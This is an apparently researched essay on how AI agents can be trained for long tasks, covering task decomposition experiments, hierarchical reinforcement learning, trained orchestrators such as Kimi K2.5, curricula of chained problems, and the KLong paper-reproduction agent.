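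In late 2018, Ought (2018) ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants. Nearly all the sessions used reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each participant saw one small part of a question and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or split it further. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, and the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the time limit made people frantic and planned to replace it with a limit on how much text each person could read and write. It was still confident the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

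A second experiment used a relay instead of a tree. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe how 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns, each continuing from the code and notes of the previous players. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The volunteers spent 48 hours in total, started 40 puzzles and solved four.

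The longest chain involved 41 players and failed, probably because of one wrong line of code. The bug was still there on the last player's turn, since a ten-minute turn was too short to understand the program well enough to find it. One participant remembered opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and spending a few whole turns reading. Turns went better when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. An agent with a short context is in a similar position, because it depends on the notes its harness has kept.

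The low success rate is weaker evidence than it looks. Forty-eight hours across 40 puzzles is an average of 72 minutes each, which might not have been enough for one person working alone on the harder ones. Some of the volunteers couldn't have solved the puzzles at all, and most had little practice at handing work over. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person working alone.

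According to its *What we do and why* (2019), Ought had by then moved from splitting up the work to splitting up the evaluation of work that an expert had already done. That could be enough for training, because an agent could do the reproduction without splitting it up, and people who each saw a small part of it could supply the grade.

Ought (2020) tested this on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The claim failed if the judges considered any step in the argument weak.

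Of the 49 arguments, 24 were for true claims and 25 for false ones. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the fullest arguments, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But Ought chose the cut-offs for that result after seeing the data. With other plausible cut-offs, accuracy fell to 59% or 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

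Ought examined nine false claims that passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The steps established that he had discussed the film's politics and was pleased the film was spreading, but not that its politics were the reason. He was pleased because of its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotations, which made it hard to show that evidence was missing.

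A long project can fail because someone left out a step. A person who checks one step at a time can catch a wrong calculation, but may not notice that nobody ran the control experiment.

All these experiments gave people an unfamiliar way of working and very little time. Even a weak model can benefit from splitting a task when the right split is known in advance. EleutherAI, a research group, reports that GPT-3 could solve some arithmetic problems only when it received them in pieces. Ought's participants had difficulty because they also had to find, describe and check the pieces.

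### Splitting the two-week reproduction

Reproducing a research paper is easier to split than most research, because the paper shows what the finished work should look like. An expert might divide it like this:

| Part | How somebody could grade it | What the grade depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the dataset | Compare its size and totals with those in the paper | Only the data and the paper |
| Program the method's main formula | Run it on small inputs with known answers | Only the code and the paper |
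| Choose the training settings | Compare several short runs | The cleaned data and the working code |
| Run the main experiment | Compare the numbers with the published ones | Every earlier choice |
| Decide which experiments to drop when the budget runs low | See whether the finished report still supports its conclusions | Results that don't exist yet |

Cleaning the data and programming the formula are each good training tasks on their own. They take hours instead of days, many papers require something similar, and a program can do much of the grading. An agent could practise them thousands of times for the cost of a few full reproductions.

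Choosing the training settings and running the main experiment can also become separate tasks if an expert supplies the earlier work. The agent would start on day five with clean data and working code, so it could practice the later stages even if its own attempts usually fail before then. Grading would also be fairer, because bad data could no longer cause a poor result.

But an agent that always starts from an expert's files gets no practice working from its own flawed ones. In a real attempt, the data on day five may contain a mistake from day two, and the agent has to detect it and return to the earlier work. Wu and colleagues had a related problem at the upper levels of their tree, where the model had to work from its own imperfect summaries. Some of the training therefore has to join the steps together, so that the agent continues from its own work.

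Joining the programs can also reveal faults that testing each one separately would miss. Suppose the data code stores the brightness of an image as numbers from 0 to 1, while the model code is written for numbers from 0 to 255. Each program works as designed, but together they produce a useless result. An expert can prevent this failure by specifying the format when splitting the task, but only if they anticipate the problem.

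Deciding which experiments to drop is the hardest step to teach separately. On day seven, an agent might give up a comparison to repeat the main experiment. That choice is sensible if the repeat exposes a fluke, but wasteful if it only confirms what was already certain. A grader could judge the reasoning at the time, but would need to understand most of the project, and the grade would still be a prediction. The agent also learns little about such rare decisions from a single reward at the end.

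### Do most long projects split into short ones?

If nearly all long work consists of short pieces, developers could train mostly on short tasks and worry much less about length. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues for a version of this premise in *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, where he proposes measuring general AI by time. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-month AGI, for example, would have to beat them at carrying out medium-term plans and supervising large projects. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, take much longer, but he argues that people can almost always break them into subtasks that don't require knowledge of the whole.

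One reader replied that in mathematics, finding the right way to break up the problem is often the hard part. The reader thought that an average undergraduate's level of reasoning, run at enormous speed, might match a mathematician who has a year, but doubted that it would match one who has fifty. Ngo's example of Fermat's last theorem supports the reply. The theorem was open for about 350 years, and for most of that time nobody could have listed the steps now known to prove it. Mathematicians eventually showed that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, which gave Andrew Wiles a definite piece to prove.

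The claim that long projects can be split into steps may refer to finished projects or to new ones. People can describe almost any finished project as a series of short steps, and those steps can serve as training examples. But an agent working on a new project needs to find the steps before it knows how the project ends, and splitting finished projects doesn't show that it can.

The size of the pieces matters too. Ngo's argument allows pieces that take an expert up to a year, which leaves plenty of time to learn the background and correct mistakes. Ought's volunteers had only 90 seconds or ten minutes, so their failures don't refute Ngo. But his argument also gives no reason to expect that two weeks of work will split into ten-minute pieces. For the reproduction, each piece should probably take a few hours, long enough to read the relevant part of the paper and test some code.

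*AGISF Week 4*, a set of course notes on task decomposition, also uses the example of going to the Moon, which no single person could do but humanity managed by dividing the work. This is good evidence that people can split very large projects, although the engineers had years of training, knew what the project was for and could talk to each other. The notes also give a counterargument, that some tasks are inherently serial. That limits how fast a group can work, but it doesn't prevent splitting, as the shuffling problem shows.

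The notes also cite a 1999 chess game as a sign that better judgement can matter more than additional workers. In that game, Garry Kasparov beat a large online team that had help from strong players. This is little evidence about splitting tasks, because it is only one game and the team voted on moves instead of dividing up the analysis. But the point about judgement also applies to research, where somebody has to choose which of many possible pieces of work is worth doing.

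*How To Choose A Subproblem*, an essay by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who mentors junior colleagues, describes how talented newcomers struggle with 400-hour problems, though they would quickly solve 400 one-hour problems if somebody handed them over. Nobody can write out the 400 steps in advance, so newcomers have to learn to separate the next 20-hour problem from the large one, and then one-hour problems from that. Doing this well takes practice and facts about the particular problem, which often emerge only during the work. The essay recommends plotting graphs because a graph can reveal something that changes the plan, even when nobody can predict what.

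This affects what experts could usefully write down as training data. A detailed plan for the reproduction would start to go wrong at the first surprise, such as an appendix that contradicts the paper's main text. Milestones would hold up better. For example, a program can check whether the code matches the paper's simplest published result to within one percentage point, and the agent can choose how to get there. Kim and colleagues similarly rewarded completed blocks of a Sudoku, but those blocks are visible from the start. In an original study, the expert could set only the first few milestones before results came in. A record of how and why the expert then revised the plan would contain the decisions that the finished plan leaves out.

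## Can a model do the splitting itself?

An expert's plan for a two-week project may fail as soon as something unexpected happens, so the agent has to be able to make and revise the plan itself. One way to train this is hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides the decisions between two policies. The upper policy chooses a subgoal, such as getting the data into the form the paper used, and the lower policy takes the actions to reach it. When the lower policy finishes or gets stuck, the upper policy chooses again.

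The idea goes back to the options framework of Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999). *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an option as a course of action that lasts several steps and has its own policy and stopping rule. Suppose the reproduction takes 2,000 turns and each subgoal lasts about 50. The upper policy then makes about 40 decisions, and the lower policy works in stretches of about 50 turns, so neither has to learn from a chain of 2,000. Early systems chose from a fixed set of options, but a language model can write any subgoal in words.

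The attempt itself takes as long as before, though, and both levels still need a reward.

### What each level learns from

In an early version for language models, the two levels were the message and the token. The upper level in *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) doesn't choose subgoals at all. It is a critic, a model that predicts future reward. For a message a in situation s, training moves the critic's prediction Q(s, a) towards

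r + γ · V(s′)

where r is any reward that arrives straight after the message, V(s′) is the average reward the critic expects from the next situation, and γ slightly discounts later rewards. The lower level picks the tokens. At the end of each message it receives the critic's estimate of that message's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). So the upper level learns from the task's reward, and the lower level learns from the upper level's prediction.

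Zhou and colleagues tested this on text games and a simulated shop. In Twenty Questions, the model had to guess one of 157 words and lost a point per turn. PPO, a standard algorithm, needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. Some of that hundredfold gain probably comes from ArCHer's critic also learning from old attempts, which PPO discards, rather than from the hierarchy. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

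Peng and colleagues train a single model to choose subgoals and act on them. At each turn, the model writes whether to keep or switch the current subgoal, then the subgoal, then an action. If the task is to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, the model might keep "find the cup" for several turns before switching to "clean the cup". An agent without explicit subgoals sometimes heads for the cabinet before it has picked anything up.

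There is no reward for completing a subgoal. Both levels learn from the task's own reward, with a critic that makes two predictions: V_high, the expected reward when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and V_low, the expected reward while it pursues the current one. Without discounting, and looking only one step ahead, the learning signals are:

- **For choosing a subgoal:** the reward received while pursuing it, plus V_high at the end, minus V_high at the start.
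- **For an action:** the reward for that turn, plus the prediction after it, minus V_low before it. After the last action under a subgoal, the prediction is V_high.
- **For switching:** V_high minus V_low for the old subgoal, from the same state. If the difference is positive, training makes switching more likely.

Suppose the critic predicts a 0.40 chance of reproducing the paper when the agent sets itself the subgoal of choosing a data split, and a 0.55 chance once it has chosen one. That subgoal gets a credit of +0.15. If a badly configured experiment on day six lowers the prediction, it gets a negative signal even if the whole attempt succeeds. Basic GRPO can't provide that signal. But the critic has to learn its predictions from finished attempts, which are scarce for two-week tasks.

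Peng and colleagues trained small models on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. To separate the effect of the credit scheme from that of the prompt, they also gave the subgoal prompt to other training methods. These are the success rates on ALFWorld for a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | Ordinary prompt | Subgoal prompt |
|---|---|---|
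| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO, which gives credit to individual steps | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not applicable | 95.3% |

HiPER builds on PPO and beats ordinary PPO by 27 points. About half of that gain comes from asking the model to state a subgoal, and the rest comes from the way HiPER assigns credit. Its lead over GiGPO with the same prompt is only 4 points, averaged over three runs, so it could be partly luck. The gains were especially large on chores with several stages. On tasks that involve finding and placing two objects, success rose from 56% with ordinary PPO to 91% with HiPER. The model also learned when to persist with a subgoal, switching often at first and later keeping each one for several turns.

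These results show that a model can learn to use subgoals without anyone labelling them. But the tasks are short and have obvious stages, and finding the cup is a much easier subgoal to think of than running the right next experiment.

### Handing parts to other agents

A model can also hand subgoals to other agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as a system in which one orchestrator plans the work, creates subagents as it goes, and combines their results. The orchestrator gives each subagent a role, a model, a set of tools and instructions, and several subagents can work at once. Each subagent can start with a nearly empty context, which helps when the full record of a project is too long to fit in one model's context window.

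Most such systems rely on prompting, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator by reinforcement learning and described the method in its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model. Training changes only the orchestrator, which treats what they send back like the output of any other tool. Its reward is

λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

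where r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete.

The bonus for creating subagents exists because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself and never learns whether delegation would help. On its own, this bonus would teach the orchestrator to create many subagents with nothing useful to do, so a second bonus, r_finish, rewards only completed subtasks. An orchestrator could presumably still collect both bonuses by assigning trivial subtasks. Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, after which only the final result counts.

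A limit on "critical steps" also discourages pointless delegation. The critical steps at each stage are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent. Suppose an agent has to search 60 websites at 10 steps each. Twenty subagents with three sites each would need 31 critical steps, including one for the orchestrator. If one subagent got 41 sites and the other 19 got one each, the total would be 411. Adding twenty idle subagents to the even split would leave the total at 31, so by this measure the orchestrator neither gains nor loses by creating them. Critical steps track waiting time and ignore total computing.

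The training tasks contained no instruction to delegate, but many gave the orchestrator a reason to do so because they required broad searches that a single agent could hardly finish within its step limit. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the swarm scored 79.0%, compared with about 73% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times faster on such searches. These searches are easy to split because one lookup rarely depends on another. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training the orchestrator from the benefit of having more agents.

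There is little independent evidence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial system, among those it reviewed, whose developer had publicly disclosed training the orchestrator this way. It also concluded that Moonshot had not published enough for others to reproduce the full method.

### Could short tasks be chained indefinitely?

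If an orchestrator can split work well, a model that is reliable for a few hours might be able to handle projects of any length. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes this argument: at some time horizon T, an orchestrator should be able to cut any project into T-hour pieces, and the whole system could then do tasks far longer than T. The reader's weak guess was that 8-hour pieces would be enough for most tasks. The argument needs four premises:

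- Someone can write the plan early enough to hand out the pieces.
- The pieces have clean interfaces, so a worker doesn't need to understand the whole project.
- The system notices when a piece is wrong.
- Splitting the work doesn't add too much to its cost.

All four seem to hold fairly well for one kind of work, software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% time horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years as of March 2026, far beyond METR's figures. An agent can write a set of tests, then keep fixing whatever fails. A bad decision rarely ruins the project because a later test exposes it.

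One commenter thought these tasks were shorter than they looked. The commenter proposed measuring a task by how long each person would have to work on it before leaving, if you could use as many people as you liked. When the task is to rebuild an existing program, a newcomer can pick one failing test, see how the original handles it and write the missing part. The commenter thought the agents' horizon might be only a few days or a week by that measure. Greenblatt broadly agreed, but said that a one-week horizon by this measure could have much larger effects than a one-week horizon by METR's.

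Greenblatt suggested capping total labour at about 100 times what the task would normally take, because without a cap a system could waste almost any amount of labour and still count as successful. He was very unsure how much agents could achieve under such a cap. The commenter expected the slowdown to be modest for software that is easy to check, and much larger for experiments like Ought's, which used far shorter turns and problems that were harder to split.

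Shorter turns leave a smaller share of time for useful work if catching up takes just as long. If each worker spends c hours of a T-hour turn catching up, the total working time rises by a factor of T / (T − c). That factor is only 1.14 for an hour of reading in an 8-hour turn, but 5 for eight minutes of reading in a ten-minute turn. The catch-up time will usually grow with the project. Agents have an advantage because they read far faster than people, and Greenblatt finds them extremely good at picking up a complicated project from clear notes. They are also cheap. If an agent's labour costs a hundredth as much per hour as a person's, the agent can take a hundred times as many hours for the same total cost.

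**Noticing errors.** If the two-week reproduction splits into ten 8-hour pieces and the agent gets each one right half the time, all ten will be right in about one attempt in a thousand without checks. If a checker accepts all good work and rejects 90% of bad work, and the agent retries until each piece passes, all ten will be right 39% of the time. With a checker that rejects 99% of bad work, that rises to 91%, and the agent still needs only about two tries per piece. Success therefore depends heavily on the checker's accuracy, and for most research nobody has a checker that accurate.

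The calculation also assumes that each retry has an independent chance of success. But GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, and when a piece of the work is like those tasks, the orchestrator has to split the work differently.

**Interfaces.** Anyone replacing an existing program can look at it to see what each part of the replacement must do, but original work has no such reference. Greenblatt notes that software is substantially harder to build piece by piece when it has complicated algorithms or runs many processes at once. The commenter expected a huge team of people with little context to produce code that is hard to maintain and full of mistakes wherever the tests don't cover it. The commenter saw roughly that pattern in what agents produce today.

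**Planning** looks like the weakest premise for research. The orchestrator doesn't need a complete plan at the start, since it can choose each piece after seeing the last result, as HiPER does with subgoals. But then it has to follow the whole project. If it makes 40 decisions that would each take a person 15 minutes, it is doing ten hours of connected work, which is longer than the 8-hour pieces it hands out. Chaining would also move the hardest decisions to the orchestrator without making them easier. Greenblatt finds that models have poor judgement in many areas when the right call isn't obvious, and that this is improving substantially more slowly than their general ability as agents.

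### When every part passes and the whole fails

An orchestrator can sometimes detect a bad split before the task ends. If subagents keep failing the same subtask, it may be too large or lack something they need. If one subtask takes far longer than the rest, the division was probably uneven. Joining rough versions early helps catch mismatched interfaces. In the reproduction, the agent could run ten images through the unfinished data code and model code on day one, and would soon see that the two use different brightness scales.

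A missing part can escape all of these checks. For this reason, *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a system for long research questions, audits the finished report. If the audit finds two or more unverified claims, any contradicted claim, or at most one candidate answer, the harness removes the tool for submitting reports and gives the orchestrator another turn, in which it can create new tasks. This catches gaps that leave a trace in the report, but a control experiment that nobody thought of might not leave one.

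If the project still fails, training has to put the blame somewhere. Take the brightness mismatch again, and suppose a HiPER-style critic doesn't see it coming:

| Subgoal | Predicted success before | Predicted success after | Credit from the next prediction | Credit from the final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the data code | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Write the model code | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
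| Join them and run | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

If credit comes from the next prediction, nearly all the blame goes to the step that revealed the problem, whereas credit from the final result spreads the blame across every choice of subgoal, including sensible ones. HiPER has a setting that moves between these extremes. In either case, the individual actions that produced the data code aren't blamed, because HiPER scores them using the critic's prediction at the end of their own subgoal. They would start to lose credit only after the critic had been trained on enough of these failures to predict one.

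In Kimi K2.5, the orchestrator takes all the blame for a failure, since training never changes the subagents. That is fair for the brightness mismatch, because both subagents did what the orchestrator asked and it failed to specify a format. Early in training, however, the orchestrator would still get the bonus for completed subtasks, even though the split didn't work. It also takes the blame for a subagent's unnoticed mistake. This could teach it to check important results or to give the same job to two subagents, but the subagent itself learns nothing. Moonshot accepted this drawback because a failed project doesn't reveal which agent was at fault, and because it expected training all the agents together to be unstable.

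## How are long training tasks built, and do skills learned on shorter ones carry over?

An agent needs tasks to practise on, whether it works alone or through subagents. Developers call a task a training environment when it comes with instructions, starting files, software, tools, limits on time and computing, and a way to score the result.

The environment also has to be easy to reset and copy, because every attempt must begin from the same state. As an agent works, it installs software, overwrites data and leaves behind unfinished code that the next attempt could use. If a person took ten minutes to clean up after each attempt, eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would require more than 1,300 hours. Developers avoid this with containers, which package files and software so that a machine can start a fresh copy quickly and delete it afterwards. To train KLong, their agent for reproducing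 papers, Liu and colleagues built a system that manages over 25,000 such packages and can run more than 10,000 copies at once.

A task therefore needs more than a checkable result. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that it must also be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way every time. His example is computer use, where models have improved more slowly than at coding, although it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item. A thousand agents can each add a feature to their own copy of a program, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can build imitations of common websites, but each one takes a lot of labour. Patel expects this to get much easier once coding agents can build accurate imitations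 themselves. He acknowledges that the slow progress likely has other causes too, such as the small amount of good visual data in pre-training.

Some work has no such workaround. A developer can't rerun an election a thousand times to find out which of the candidate's decisions won it, and a new company may take years to succeed or fail. Patel is right about those outcomes, but parts of the work can still become training tasks. An agent could draft the same legal brief a thousand times for lawyers to grade. The reward would then measure the lawyers' opinion of the brief, and a brief they rate highly may still lose the case.

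Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He thinks this approach makes little sense if we are close to AI that learns the way people do.

### Chaining short problems

Short problems with known answers are plentiful, and *h1* joins them into longer ones without anyone writing new questions. It takes school maths problems from the GSM8K collection and makes each answer an input to the next problem. In one chain, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, so she makes $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount, and after some gifts she is $5 short. The 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter that James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The reward depends only on this last number,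 so a mistake in the babysitting problem carries through the chain and makes the final answer wrong.

Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1%. *h1* attributes the gap to skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate values. Its remedy is a curriculum that trains for 200 updates on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to five. The other methods in this table used the same total amount of computing as the full curriculum:

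| Training | One problem | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% |
| All lengths mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Curriculum up to three | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 8.6% |
| Curriculum up to five | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% |

Most of the improvement on five-problem chains came from training on shorter ones. Success rose from 3.6% to 8.6% by the end of training on chains of three, and the last two stages added just over a point. The final model is still far from reliable, succeeding about a fifth as often as the 47% that its accuracy on single problems would predict if errors were independent. The run that mixed all lengths did poorly, perhaps because of some problem other than a lack of useful feedback, which alone should leave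 a model roughly where it started.

*h1* also offers a proof that growing lengths help. Let q_j be the probability of getting step j right when all the earlier steps were right, so that the chance of completing H steps is

q₁ · q₂ · … · q_H

A curriculum works on step k only once the earlier steps are reliable, so most attempts reach step k and provide information about it. To complete all H steps with probability c, each step has to reach a reliability of 1 − ε, where

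ε ≈ −ln(c) / H

The number of attempts needed per update then grows only in proportion to H, whereas with training at full length it would grow exponentially. Rewarding each step separately would achieve the same improvement.

The proof assumes that the model has a separate set of weights for each step's position in the chain, plus one set that all steps share. It also assumes that the model doesn't forget earlier steps, and that a step doesn't become drastically harder to improve as it nears the required reliability. Real networks don't have separate weights for each step, and training in the experiment moved on before each step became reliable. Completing five steps half the time would require each step to succeed about 87% of the time, but the final model's results imply that it got the second problem right only about 68% of the time after solving the first. The proof therefore gives a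 good reason to try a curriculum, but it doesn't describe what happened in this experiment.

Some of the skill carried over to other kinds of problem. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, a gain of between one and two problems. Training on single problems brought it to 6.9%. Accuracy on logic puzzles rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, whereas training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. Performance on geometry got slightly worse.

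*R-HORIZON* (2025) found a similar gap in much stronger models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of single problems from AIME 2025 but only 24.6% of five-problem chains. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 51% of the chains. Models often stopped before answering every problem, and they tended to recheck their reasoning only on the current one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of problems did better than one trained on single problems, both on pairs and on single AIME 2024 problems, where it scored 65.4% compared with 57.9%.

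Chains like these are easy to build and can be any length. The model has to carry results forward, but it never has to decide what to do next because the prompt lists the problems in order.

### Turning research papers into tasks

KLong's training tasks do require such decisions. Liu and colleagues use one agent to collect papers from the past five years of three leading machine-learning conferences, and a filter keeps the high-quality, high-impact ones. A second agent reads each paper and its official code, then writes a rubric for grading reproductions. The harness blocks the official code's web address so that an agent attempting the task can't copy the code.

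Claude 4.5 Sonnet then attempted the tasks, and Liu and colleagues kept thousands of runs that passed checks on quality and score. They used supervised fine-tuning to train KLong, a 106-billion-parameter model, to imitate those runs.

KLong was trained on overlapping pieces of each run because whole runs were too long for its context. Every piece starts with the task description and the part where the agent reads the paper, followed by one stretch of the run. If 120 turns fit after that opening, the pieces might cover turns 1 to 120, 101 to 220, 201 to 320 and so on. The overlap gives the first new actions in each piece some recent history. But the action at turn 650 may depend on a decision at turn 90, which its piece doesn't include. Unless the agent's files or notes record that decision, KLong learns to copy the action without the information that explains it.

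Reinforcement learning came last. A full attempt can take more than 12 hours, which Liu and colleagues considered too long for training, so they stopped attempts after two hours in the first stage, four in the second and six in the third. An AI grader scored the code each attempt had produced. Partial credit is essential here because few attempts would be complete after two hours. The short limit could also discourage useful long experiments, since an agent graded after two hours has little reason to start one that gives results only after ten.

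Stopping every attempt at the same time also sent them all to the grader at once, so the machines that had been running them sat idle during grading. Liu and colleagues used this time to start attempts for the next round, and carried unfinished ones over.

They tested the agent after each stage on PaperBench, a set of 20 papers to reproduce:

| Training so far | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
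| General fine-tuning | 38.63 | |
| Imitation of Claude's runs | 55.92 | +17.29 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2-hour limit | 57.29 | +1.37 |
| Reinforcement learning, 4-hour limit | 58.65 | +1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning, 6-hour limit | 62.59 | +3.94 |

Imitation accounts for 72% of the total gain. It also lengthened the agent's runs from 115 turns over an hour and a half to 733 turns over nearly nine hours. Before imitation, the agent may have scored poorly partly because it stopped so early. The comparison doesn't show how much the overlapping pieces helped, since no version of KLong learned from the same runs split differently.

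Reinforcement learning added 6.67 points, more than half of them in the last stage. The model may have learned more from longer attempts, but the last stage also gave it extra training. A run with the same amount of training at a constant two-hour limit would help to separate these effects. The grader in training was a different model from the one PaperBench uses, which makes it less likely that KLong simply learned to produce what its training grader scored highly, although any AI grader makes mistakes.

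In a comparison with models from 2025, KLong scored 62.6, ahead of GPT-5 (52.3), the far larger Kimi K2 Thinking (51.3), Grok 4 (47.2) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (47.1). Only Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the model it had imitated, scored higher (69.8), and KLong still beat it on eight of the 20 papers. Because KLong trained specifically to reproduce papers, its lead over Kimi is stronger evidence of the value of practising one kind of task than of general ability.

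The method requires a model that can already do the work. Developers of the strongest models have no better model to imitate, so they need records from people or the best attempts of their own earlier models.

### Does the skill carry over?

Liu and colleagues also tested KLong on four other benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning. After it, KLong fixed 314 of 500 software bugs, up from 304. It completed 8 of 48 difficult command-line tasks, up from 7, and 23 of 300 security tasks, up from 15. It matched or beat the median human entrant in 6 of 22 machine-learning competitions, up from 5. All four scores rose, but each gain is small enough to be luck. KLong had already been trained to imitate Claude's runs before both rounds of testing, so the results also can't show how much imitation carried over.

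Those benchmarks tested whether training on one kind of task helped with other kinds. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) used small models to study a separate problem, going from short to long versions of the same task. The agents sorted, filtered and transformed tables through a fixed series of steps. At each step, the agent saw every table made so far and two possible actions, one of them correct. It had to choose an action and write the command for it, and was allowed some rejected commands.

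Nie and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter model four-step tasks. It completed all 20 four-step test tasks, but only 5 of 20 with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. Compounding of small errors can't explain this, because even when the researchers supplied a correct history, the model chose correctly on only about half of the later steps in the sixteen-step tasks, roughly the same as guessing between two actions.

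The extra tables on display mattered a great deal. When Nie and colleagues showed only the contents of the tables needed for the correct next action, the same model completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of 20 sixteen-step tasks, so length alone wasn't the obstacle. However, the reduced display also gave the model a hint, because it depended on which action was correct. Naming the relevant tables while leaving everything visible also helped, but not as much.

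Models can also fail after practicing at full length. In all three training runs, models that learned sixteen-step tasks with the reduced display completed all 50 test tasks in that format but none when every table was visible. A much larger model, with 27 billion parameters and no training on these tasks, completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step tasks with every table visible, so the problem may shrink as models improve. On ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, training with a reduced display improved the choice of actions with both the reduced and the full display.

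These experiments used imitation, not reinforcement learning, and the agent never had to come up with an action itself. Still, they suggest that when an agent starts partway through a project, developers should leave in irrelevant files and old notes along with the few clean files it needs, so that it practises making decisions in the clutter of a long project.

Longer examples can also teach bad habits. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model's command-line work, and varied how much of each run it learned from. They then gave it eight attempts at every task in a benchmark:

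| Tokens kept from each run | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 24 | 78 | 10 |
| 8,000 | 25 | 97 | 22 |
| 12,000 | 29 | 111 | 35 |
| 16,000 | 26 | 110 | 51 |

The model that learned from the shortest examples tended to stop too early. The 16,000-token model tended to continue unnecessarily, and its successful attempts averaged 12.7 rounds of interaction, compared with 10.8 for the 12,000-token model. Dang and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing variety of situations late in a run. Each situation appears in only a few examples, so the model learns from it less reliably. The difference between 29 and 26 tasks is small, and the error margins come from repeated tests, which may not capture chance variation in training.

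Choosing the examples more carefully helped. Dang and colleagues first trained on the early part of every run, then continued with only the later parts that the model already considered most likely. Successful attempts at 16,000 tokens rose from 110 to 126. Using only half the long examples still produced 122 successes and cut training time by 23%. So the long examples were useful, at least when they were close to what the model might have done itself. KLong benefited from much longer runs, but it is also about 13 times as large.

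### Does week-long skill need week-long training?

Before anyone could train agents on day-long tasks, researchers disagreed about the horizon length hypothesis, which holds that a task is harder for AI to learn the longer the feedback takes to arrive. Balancing a broom gives feedback in under a second, but feedback on running a company can take months or years. If the hypothesis is right, learning to run a company should take far more computing than learning to balance a broom.

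In Habryka's 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo doubted that this would matter much. He expected a lot of training on short tasks plus a little on long ones to work, perhaps after a few years of tinkering. His rough figures were 100 trillion short predictions and at most 100 million tasks of a million seconds each. A million seconds is nearly 12 days, about as long as the paper reproduction. His upper limit would total about three million years of work, and KLong's thousands of runs amount to a tiny fraction of that.

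Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster, had originally thought training on medium or long tasks was the more likely path. By the time of the dialogue she largely agreed with Kokotajlo that the default was language models trained on short tasks, plus tinkering. But she expected this to take larger models and more tinkering than he did, partly because models were poor at learning from what they saw while working. An agent on a long project needs that ability because much of what it must know comes up only during the work. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, she proposes testing whether practice on data that is easy to collect, such as games and simulations, helps with messy real tasks like booking flights.

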